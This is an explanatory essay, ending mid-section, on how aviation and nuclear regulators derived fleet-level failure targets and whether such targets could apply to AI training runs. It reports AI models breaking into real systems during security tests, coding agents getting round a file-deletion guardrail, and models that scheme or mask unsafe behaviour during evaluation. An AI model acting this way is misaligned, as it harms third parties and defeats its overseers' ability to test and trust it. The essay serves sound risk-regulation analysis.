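# Fleet-level failure targets in aviation and nuclear safety as a model for AI training runs

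## Failure rates, fleets and the argument for applying them to AI

A fleet-level failure target limits how often a serious accident may happen across all the units of a technology, such as every aircraft of one type or every reactor in a country. Regulators usually express this limit as a per-unit target, the highest failure probability they will accept for one unit of activity. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of each failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing to about one in a billion per flight hour. Nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that severely damages the reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years (years of operation summed across reactors). Some writers on AI safety have asked whether similar targets could limit the chance of a catastrophic AI failure, including one caused by a model that secretly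 pursues its own goals.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance (in biology or hacking, say) at which a developer must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these with the aviation figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting these thresholds seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely the harm was. That same year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting definitions as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, though it also notes work towards probabilistic measures.

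*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) goes further and calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, modelled on the expert consensus behind aviation's one-in-a-billion figure. At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries and from AI companies. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes their exchange under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants objected that frontier systems are new, keep changing and serve general purposes, so past incidents provide little basis for estimates. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

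### Rates, exposure and totals

Exposure is the amount of activity over which a failure can occur. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, a reference list for reliability data, defines exposure time as the time during which the events of interest can happen, and requires a stated unit, such as reactor-critical-years or system-operating-hours. Exposure can also be counted in events, such as rocket launches, surgical operations or training runs. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. When the rate is small, it nearly equals the probability of a failure in any one unit of exposure, so engineers often use the two interchangeably.

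A failure rate depends heavily on which cases are counted as ones where the failure "can possibly happen". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a 2026 search by the AI company Anthropic for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After a fourth came to light, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably never involved an internet connection. Only 9.2 million showed signs of one, and the rate over those is one in 2.3 million.

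To get from a rate to a total, let *p* be the probability of failure in one unit and *N* the number of units. The expected number of failures is the rate times the exposure:

expected failures = *N* × *p*

The chance of at least one failure takes another step. A single unit gets through without failing with probability 1 − *p*. If the units are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, all *N* get through with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Whatever remains is the chance that something fails:

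chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Take a *p* of 1 in 1,000.

| Units (*N*) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.996% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Over ten units, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are practically the same, so multiplying *N* by *p* is good enough for both. They differ because a fleet with two failures counts twice toward the expected number but only once toward the chance of at least one. The difference is negligible as long as double failures are rare. When *N* × *p* reaches 0.1, multiplying overstates the chance of a failure by about 5 percent (0.1 against 0.095). When it reaches 1, multiplying gives a chance of 100 percent, although more than a third of such fleets would have no failures. Above 1, the product is still the expected number of failures, but it can't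 be a probability.

Which of the two quantities matters more depends on the harm. The expected number of failures is the natural measure when people can repair and pay for them, since the costs add up, but the chance of at least one failure matters when a single failure leaves no second attempt.

The failure rate allowed for each unit can be found by dividing the total risk society will tolerate by the number of units. A society that will tolerate a 1 percent chance of any failure over 1,000 units can allow each unit a chance of about 1 in 100,000. If the fleet grows to 10,000 units, either the allowance for each unit shrinks to 1 in a million or the total risk rises. Regulators can also divide a total among kinds of failure. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches, where explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure once had separate limits of 30 in a million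 each. A single combined limit of 100 in a million later replaced them, which left the overall allowance about the same.

### Training runs, fine-tunes, instances and scheming

A training run produces a model by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data or earn a high score. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) separates pretraining, which builds broad knowledge of the world, from the later tuning that shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Large runs are expensive and comparatively few, and Koessler and colleagues thought that much of the risk from frontier AI could stem from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large run or release the resulting model. Several products can also share a model from one run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying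 model, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. If training had left a hidden goal in that model, both products would contain it.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task or subject, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. A fine-tune is one round of this training or the model it produces. Fine-tuning can be cheap, and *Train the Trainers* (2026), which covers models for mental health support on the battlefield, mentions low-rank adapters, a technique that reduces the computing power and memory needed. The original developer is not always the one who does it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and whoever downloads them can train them further without telling anybody. It makes sense to speak of a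 failure probability for one fine-tune, and researchers have begun to ask for it. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a forecaster receives a description of a 1,000-example dataset, the training recipe and the definition of a specific misbehaviour, and must give the probability that the fine-tuned model will show that misbehaviour to a statistically significant degree.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A popular model may run as a very large number of instances at once, all with identical parameters, but identical parameters do not guarantee identical conduct, because inputs differ and the generation of text usually involves some chance. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and collected 43 attempts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected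 real people and organisations in nine of them. That is 21 percent of attempts by one and the same model. (The testers had left internet access on and switched the usual cyber safeguards off, so nobody should read this as a rate for ordinary use.)

An AI system schemes when it deliberately hides goals its developers did not intend so that it can pursue them later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power afterwards. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines a schemer by its conduct, as a system that behaves as intended while it believes it is in training or under evaluation and follows its own goals when it believes it is not. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies the term more loosely to any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and its examples include coding agents that got round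 a guardrail against deleting files. The choice of definition affects any count of failures. One would count Carlsmith's schemers by training run, because training produces them, but would count guardrail evasions on single tasks by instance.

Researchers disagree about how likely scheming is. Carlsmith argues that if performing well in training helps a model gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead it to perform well, and training could produce any of them. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which may reduce its performance, and the strategy may not work anyway. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a model would scheme if it were goal-directed, somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and given standard training on long real-world tasks. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) is more sceptical of the field. It compares research on scheming to earlier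 attempts to find language in apes, and divides the claim that AI systems scheme into several smaller ones, including that a system has goals that diverge from human ones and that it tends to pursue them autonomously.

The total risk across many runs may matter even to someone who sides with the sceptics. Suppose the chance of scheming in any one run or fine-tune is 1 in 1,000. That is reassuring for a company about to train one model, but over 1,000 independent runs and fine-tunes, the chance of at least one case of scheming is 63 percent, as the table shows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that a very small failure rate can still produce many failures across millions of uses, though it grants that many applications do not need perfect behaviour.

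Developers' published assurances do not settle the matter, because they are given in words rather than numbers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and restated its claim that the company's next models are "relatively unlikely" to end up with coherent, dangerous and unintended goals if it keeps to its present training methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates undetected severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. These judgements may all be sound for the models concerned, but "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 100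 or 1 in 100,000. Over a hundred independent models, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent at the first rate and 0.1 percent at the second.

### The argument in five premises

Applying the aviation and nuclear power approach to AI would mean deciding how much risk from all AI development together is tolerable, dividing it by the number of units, and letting a developer go ahead only after showing that its unit stays below the resulting figure. This can work only if five things are true.

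1. *A tolerable total risk can be named.* The computer scientist Stuart Russell has urged governments to do this, telling NDTV that they should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A total also needs a period. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that risk assessors typically work with one year, which keeps their estimates consistent.

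2. *There is a countable unit to divide the total among.* Training runs, fine-tunes and instances are the obvious candidates, and they lead to wildly different targets. A tolerable total of 1 percent comes to 1 in 10,000 each over a hundred runs, and to 1 in 10 billion each over a hundred million instances.

3. *Failures of the units combine in a known way.* The expected number is *N* × *p* whether or not the units are independent, but the formula for at least one failure needs independence or some known substitute for it. Carlsmith's 25 percent shows what hangs on this. It could express the belief that a quarter of such runs produce a schemer, or the belief that there is one chance in four that practically all of them do. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one schemer is 94 percent if a quarter of runs go wrong independently, and stays near 25 percent if they all go wrong together or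 not at all.

4. *The kind of failure feared is one that such numbers can cover.* A corroded valve does not behave better on the day of an inspection. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the analogy with high-reliability engineering but adds an adversarial element that such engineering largely does not face: an advanced model may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation.

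5. *Compliance can be shown.* A developer must be able to produce evidence that its unit meets the target, and a regulator must be able to check it. Koessler and colleagues judged risk estimates for frontier AI too unreliable for this in 2024, and advised that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk left over once all safeguards are in place.

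Each premise is needed for a different reason. Without a total and a unit, there is no target. If nobody knows how failures combine, every developer could meet its target and the total could still be far from the agreed figure. If the numbers cannot cover the failure, or nobody can demonstrate compliance, there may be a target but no way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Aviation and nuclear regulation only partly meet these premises. Both leave some causes of accidents out of their numbers, and both rely on engineering judgement where data are lacking. AI's failure to satisfy a premise perfectly is therefore a sufficient objection to applying fleet-level targets to AI only if the gap is wider than the one regulators already accept for aircraft and reactors, or is of a kind that their usual remedies cannot close.

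## How aviation arrived at one in a billion per flight hour

Before the 1950s, most aircraft systems were simple and self-contained, and regulators could write a separate rule for each part. One early code required designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Vincent (2021) explains in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* that automatic landing systems changed this in the early 1960s, because they had so many connections to other equipment that their safety was no longer obvious. Regulators began to specify a level of safety and left designers to show, by analysis and testing, that they had reached it. The supersonic airliner Concorde came next, with even more complex systems, and the one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the safety standard British regulators wrote for it.

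### From Concorde to one in a billion

The fullest official account of the derivation is in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe enough. British regulators began with the accident record. In the 1960s they put the probability of a severe accident, from any cause, at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that hazards in the design of aircraft systems accounted for 10 percent of those accidents. Severe accidents of this kind should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours:

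1 in 1 million × 10% = 1 in 10 million per hour, for all system failures together

The Concorde standard stopped there. It had no figure for an individual catastrophic failure condition, because the regulators held that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable it was. They asked only that all catastrophic failure conditions together stay within one in 10 million. But a manufacturer could show this only by analysing every hazard and adding up the results, and during Concorde's certification the regulators came to see that as onerous and rather impractical. When they carried the standard over into the general British requirements, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

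1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour, for each failure condition

The figure of 100 conditions was assumed for convenience, so that manufacturers would not have to add up the rates of every condition. If every condition were exactly at the limit, an aircraft with 20 of them would have a combined rate of 1 in 50 million per hour, a fifth of the regulators' target, and an aircraft with 500 would have a combined rate of 1 in 2 million, five times the target. Both aircraft would meet the limit for each condition. The FAA's current objectives for catastrophic failure conditions set no numerical limit on the combined rate, even though the limit for each condition was originally derived from one.

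Vincent starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. Ten percent of those accidents, or four per 10 million hours, involved aircraft systems. Regulators wanted the objective to improve safety, so they set it at one per 10 million. Dividing by 100 as before gives the same one in a billion. In the FAA's version, regulators accepted the existing rate of system-related accidents as a ceiling for new aircraft, while in Vincent's they asked for a fourfold improvement. The two accounts may count different accidents, since the FAA writes of severe accidents in the 1960s and Vincent of accidents in the 1970s. In both, regulators based their tolerable total on the record of a technology that had been flying passengers for decades, and the 10 percent was a rough estimate.

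The FAA adopted the British approach in a 1982 circular to keep the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. It has kept the Concorde values ever since because it still considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. In 2021, according to Vincent, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. Those aircraft are too new to have an accident record like the one behind the original figure, which makes them a closer precedent for AI than Concorde was.

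### Severity classes

The binding American regulation requires that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects and sets a lower maximum probability for the more severe classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Required probability | Average per flight hour |
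|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
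| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

From minor upwards, each step in severity divides the limit by 100. Before they calculate anything, engineers judge which class a condition belongs to, drawing on service experience and tests where they can. An error in choosing the class can therefore make the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

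The FAA's limits are all "on the order of" the stated figure, and for hazardous and catastrophic conditions it accepts a calculated probability up to three times as high. A catastrophic condition can therefore pass at 3 in a billion per flight hour, and the FAA may allow more in individual cases. Its reason is that data on component failures are rarely precise enough to support an exact answer. If an aircraft had 100 catastrophic conditions, each with a probability of 3 in a billion per hour, the combined rate would be 3 in 10 million per hour, three times the British goal.

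The FAA will not accept a manufacturer's calculation that a condition is extremely improbable if experience indicates that the condition can happen.

### Calculating the average per flight hour

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition would occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. The definition is therefore already about a fleet. But engineers do not normally simulate one. They work out the probability for a typical flight and convert it, in four steps:

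1. Estimate the average flight for the type, including its length and the time spent in each phase, such as climb and landing.
2. Calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs on one such flight, taking in all the combinations of failures and outside events that could produce it.
3. Average that probability over many flights. This step matters when a part can break without anyone noticing, because the chance that it is already broken grows from one inspection to the next.
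4. Divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

The last step has an exception for failures that are dangerous only in one phase of flight, such as landing. An aircraft lands once however long the flight, so the FAA tells engineers to divide by one hour instead of the flight's length. A landing failure with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight therefore counts as 5 in a billion per hour, which fails even with the threefold allowance. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would give 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would pass.

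Engineers often carry out the second step with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the component failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must occur together, then add the probabilities of the different combinations that could each cause the condition.

In this example, an aircraft's flights average 2.5 hours, and it can lose a critical function in two ways. The main unit can fail in flight after its standby unit has failed undetected, or two other units, both working at takeoff, can fail on the same flight. The failure rates come from a larger example in the FAA circular.

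| Component | Failure rate per hour | Hours exposed | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| Standby unit, inspected every 1,000 hours | 4 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Third unit | 2 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Fourth unit | 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 400,000 |

The first way has a probability of 1 in 4 million times 1 in 250, or 1 in 1 billion per flight. The second has a probability of 1 in 20,000 times 1 in 400,000, or 1 in 8 billion. Together they come to 1.125 in a billion per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.45 in a billion per flight hour, less than half the limit. This estimate is slightly high, because the standby unit's probability of failure reaches 1 in 250 only just before its inspection and averages about half that. The estimate could also be much too low, because multiplying the probabilities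 is valid only if the failures are independent.

Even the most reliable of these components, the main unit, fails once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. Engineers reach one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities that they can estimate from service records. They can add outside events to the tree in the same way. For a cargo compartment fire, for example, the FAA accepts a probability of 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour, which an engineer can multiply by the chance that the fire suppression has failed.

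The FAA would now reject this design, even though it passes on the total. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the new circular accompanies, explains that earlier regulations had not prevented the certification of aircraft with hidden failures that could combine with a second failure to cause an accident. For such pairs, the FAA now also limits the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Here, one aircraft in 250 would be flying with no working standby just before the inspection, which is four times the limit. Inspecting the standby unit every 250 hours would meet the limit. In the FAA's full example, seven combinations of failures add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, and three of the seven break the limits on hidden failures.

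### What the limit permits over the life of a fleet

In the FAA's verbal definition, an extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the total operating life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses an example to connect this definition with the figure of one in a billion. Pike, in a blog post on the figure's origin, traces the example to a 1982 book on aircraft safety assessment by Lloyd and Tye. In the example, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Analysts have found 100 potentially catastrophic failures, ten in each of ten subsystems. If none is to occur in the life of the fleet, Rushby writes, each has a budget of about one in a billion per hour.

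This holds for each condition on its own. Over 10 million flight hours, a condition at the limit of one in a billion per hour has an expected 0.01 occurrences, and so a 1 percent chance of ever occurring in the fleet. But 100 such conditions together give one expected catastrophic failure. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, so most fleets built exactly to this budget would have the kind of accident it was meant to rule out.

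Pike checks the arithmetic more formally and shows that 100 conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, keep the combined probability just below one in 10 million. That is correct for a single hour, but the verbal definition covers the whole life of the fleet. Over 10 million hours, a combined rate of one in 10 million per hour gives one expected occurrence.

The gap widens as the fleet grows. Rushby's 100 aircraft would be a small fleet for a successful airliner. The FAA later assumed a fleet of 4,800 when it analyzed the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly about 430 million hours in total.

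| Hours flown by the fleet | Chance that one given condition occurs | Expected failures, all 100 conditions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 430 million | 35% | 43 | Practically 100% |

In the largest fleet, even a single condition at the limit has about a one in three chance of occurring, which hardly fits the verbal definition of something nobody expects to happen. Because the limit is the same for every fleet size, it matches that definition for a fleet about the size of the one in Rushby's example but not for larger ones.

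The target also depends on which aircraft count as the fleet. The FAA originally intended "extremely improbable" to mean that a condition would not occur on any large airliner covered by the standard. But manufacturers apply for approval one type at a time, so in practice each has to show only that the condition will not occur on its own type. If twenty types each have a 1 percent chance of a particular failure, the chance that it occurs on at least one of them is about 18 percent, and no applicant is responsible for that combined risk.

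A large fleet may have fewer than 43 catastrophic system failures, because that figure assumes 100 failure conditions per aircraft, each at the limit. An aircraft may have fewer conditions, and many may be far below the limit. The FAA also expects manufacturers to allow conservatively for uncertain data. It states that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and uses them to help judge designs, along with engineering experience and rules such as the ban on catastrophic single failures. At the rate Vincent gives for the 1970s, 430 million flight hours would have included about 1,700 accidents from all causes, far more than 43.

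The one-in-a-billion limit therefore sets a demanding standard for a design, but it does not cap the total number of accidents. A similar limit on each AI training run would have the same weakness unless a regulator lowered it as the number of runs grew. Aviation regulators have not lowered the certification figure as flying has increased.

### Fleet risk after certification

The FAA does calculate the risk to a whole fleet, but only once aircraft are in service and a problem has come to light. It uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, usually called TARAM. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the agency relies on its results when it decides whether a condition is unsafe and chooses a remedy. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the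 basic formula for failures that occur at a constant rate. In words, it is:

expected deaths = failures per hour × hours the fleet has left to fly × chance that the failure leads to an accident × share of the people on board who die × number of people on board

Without the last factor, the result is a number of "weighted events", in which an accident that kills everyone on board counts as one and an accident that kills half counts as a half. The FAA uses deaths for aircraft with 150 or more people on board and weighted events for smaller ones. Its guideline for treating a condition as a safety issue is 3 expected deaths or 0.02 weighted events over the remaining life of the fleet. The two figures match for an aircraft carrying 150 people, since 3 divided by 150 is 0.02. Analysts also compare an individual's chance of death per flight hour with a guideline of 1 in 10 million.

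Suppose a part fails once in 10 million hours on a fleet of 500 aircraft, each of which will fly eight hours a day for another 20 years. The fleet has about 29 million hours left, so the part will fail about 2.9 times. If one failure in ten leads to an accident, and each accident kills half of the 160 people on board, the expected toll is 23 deaths, almost eight times the fleet guideline. The risk to an individual is only 5 in a billion per hour, a twentieth of what the individual guideline allows. The FAA would therefore have good reason to replace the part even though it poses little risk to any one passenger.

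The FAA can use the same formula to set a repair deadline. In this example, expected deaths reach 3 after about two and a half years, and the agency would normally want the repair finished by then. When the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight, the draft handbook lowers the limit to 1 expected death, which leaves about ten months.

For large fleets, these guidelines are stricter than the certification limit. A condition that occurs once in a billion hours and kills everyone on board reaches the guideline of 0.02 weighted events after 20 million hours. If a fleet has 430 million hours left to fly, the condition would have to occur less than once in about 20 billion hours to stay under the guideline. A failure condition could therefore meet the certification limit exactly and still be one that the FAA would treat as a safety issue if it came up in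 service. The two calculations have separate purposes, and the FAA tells analysts not to use TARAM to judge whether an earlier certification was valid. Manufacturers seeking certification should err on the side of caution, but TARAM analysts should give their best estimate, because exaggerated risks could draw the agency's limited resources away from real ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators later implicated MCAS, an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety order. It told pilots to review the procedure for an uncommanded nose-down movement but did not mention MCAS, as Aerospace America noted. According to FlightGlobal, the TARAM analysis came after the directive.

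The analysis followed in December. It covered the expected 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years and assumed that Boeing would not change the design. Its most important assumption, reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), was that 99 out of 100 flight crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. The analysis projected 15.4 fatal accidents. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the projected death toll at 2,921, or about 190 per accident, and gives the life of the fleet as 30 to 40 years instead of 45.

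The projected toll was almost a thousand times the guideline of 3 deaths, but the FAA did not ground the aircraft. It left the directive in force and, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, also got Boeing to agree to tell crews around the world how to respond to the flaw. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a similar MCAS failure and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

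Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that released the analysis in December 2019, asked why the 15.4 figure had not led to a grounding. The agency replied that it had known from the start that the condition was unsafe and had already acted. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". A spokesperson added that such analyses often overstate the danger.

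The FAA's position has some logic, because a total for the life of the fleet does not show how dangerous the next few months are. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 to 45 years, 15.4 accidents would equal 2 to 4 per 100 million flight hours. That is at least 20 times the certification limit for a catastrophic condition, but within the individual-risk guideline of 1 in 10 million. On the same assumptions, with 300 aircraft flying, the expected number of deaths would have reached 1 after two or three months and 3 after six to nine months. Someone who trusted the analysis could have concluded there was time to repair the software while the aircraft kept flying.

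But these periods depend on the assumption about crews. If 10 in 100 crews, rather than 1 in 100, had failed to react in time, the projection would have been 154 accidents, and the 300 aircraft would have used up the allowance of 1 death in little more than a week. This assumption also had the least evidence behind it. In certification, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It lets manufacturers assume that pilots will take the right action if they can recognise the problem and the workload is not excessive.

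The early record of the 737 MAX suggests that the projection was too low. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry officials' estimates, based on unofficial data, of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time of the grounding. For flights of 2.5 hours, the projected rate is less than 0.1 per million. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, and the first prompted the analysis, so including it biases the comparison against the projection. The second accident is harder to attribute to chance. The projected 15.4 accidents over 45 years average about one every three years for the full fleet, but the second aircraft crashed about three months after the analysis, when Boeing had delivered only part of that fleet.

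The draft handbook now recommends that analysts vary uncertain inputs, with human reliability as a typical example, to see how much the result changes. It does not specify what managers should do when the range is wide. The National Academies found no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the results should affect a decision, either in the handbook then in use or in the order behind it. The FAA is also not obliged to act on the numbers. It describes its guidelines as ranges of risk that may require correction, and managers can consider other factors. After a later review, the Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and HSToday reported that the FAA agreed.

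## How nuclear regulators arrived at one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years

Aviation regulators could start from decades of accident records, but reactor regulators had very few accidents to count, and for almost twenty years they worked without an estimate of how likely an accident was. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably improbable, and protecting the public through containment and isolation if one happened anyway. Its engineers could not yet estimate probabilities, so nobody calculated the risk that remained after these precautions. Instead, the engineers assumed pessimistic hypothetical accidents, required plants to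 withstand them, and added further layers of protection in case one layer failed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created in 1974, works under the same law. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces the agency's search for a numerical safety goal in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in August 2025.

### One in a million, for which accident?

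In an early proposal from 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by both the frequency and the consequences of accidents, and he measured consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Under such a criterion, a regulator can accept small releases more often than large ones.

American proposals in the 1970s used the same figure, one in a million per reactor-year, but applied it to different accidents. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff applied it to any accident that exposed people to more radiation than reactor siting rules allowed, which was 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) applied it to accidents with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. Specialists generally agreed by then that an accident could exceed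 the siting limits without serious consequences, so the ACRS proposal was much more lenient.

Nobody had a method for checking a light-water reactor, the type cooled by ordinary water, against such a figure until 1975, when the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study. It was the first full application of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to these reactors. In a PRA, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each one happens. They then trace the plant's responses in order, branching wherever a safety function could work or fail. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along one path gives the frequency of that accident sequence. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. Later stages of the calculation estimate how much radioactive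 material escapes and how many people it harms.

The NRC's 2007 *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* works through an example for an existing type of light-water reactor. The example's 13 starting events branch into 1,536 sequences, but only 110 of those have an estimated frequency above 1 in 100 million per year.

In 1979 an accident badly damaged the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and a separate inquiry by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both recommended that the NRC better explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for quantitative goals in May 1979, while admitting that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision.

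### The trial goals of 1980

In October 1980, the ACRS sent the NRC a trial set of goals that limited the frequency of dangerous conditions inside the reactor, the risk to the most exposed individuals, and the total harm to society. Each limit had two numbers, a level the regulator would not accept and a lower level it should aim for. The committee also wanted to give deaths in rare accidents that kill many people at once slightly more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

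The committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the chance of large-scale fuel melting. It did not rely on a much lower figure because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate one with very high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and other events that could cause several failures at once. The goal therefore partly reflected what engineers could prove. The committee also proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted. Regulators who wanted more safety had to get it from a second barrier, which engineers could assess separately.

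The limit on total harm was set per unit of electricity generated. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces in a year at full power. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than 2. The limit covered everyone affected, however many there were, but because it was a rate, doubling the country's nuclear output would also double the number of deaths allowed.

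### Three arguments from the size of the fleet

Three other proposals from the 1980s did begin with a total for the fleet. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, argued in May 1981 that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should recur only about once in several decades across the expected population of reactors. It expressed this as less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The two figures fit a fleet of a few hundred reactors. At that rate, 200 reactors would have such an accident on average once in 50 years, and 300 reactors once in 33 years. The Forum's other reasons for limiting core damage were to keep designers from concentrating too much on containing accidents instead of preventing them, to spare people near plants frightening events, and to reduce economic losses.

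General Atomic, a reactor company, made a more elaborate proposal in 1981. Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell divided possible accidents into bands according to the chance that they would happen at any time in the whole life of the US nuclear programme. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year marked the events with a 50 percent chance of happening, and the company wanted plants to prevent any identifiable injury to the public from events at least that frequent. An accident at that frequency has an even chance of happening over about 6,900 reactor-years, which would be some 170 reactors operating for 40 years each:

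1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^6,900 ≈ 50%

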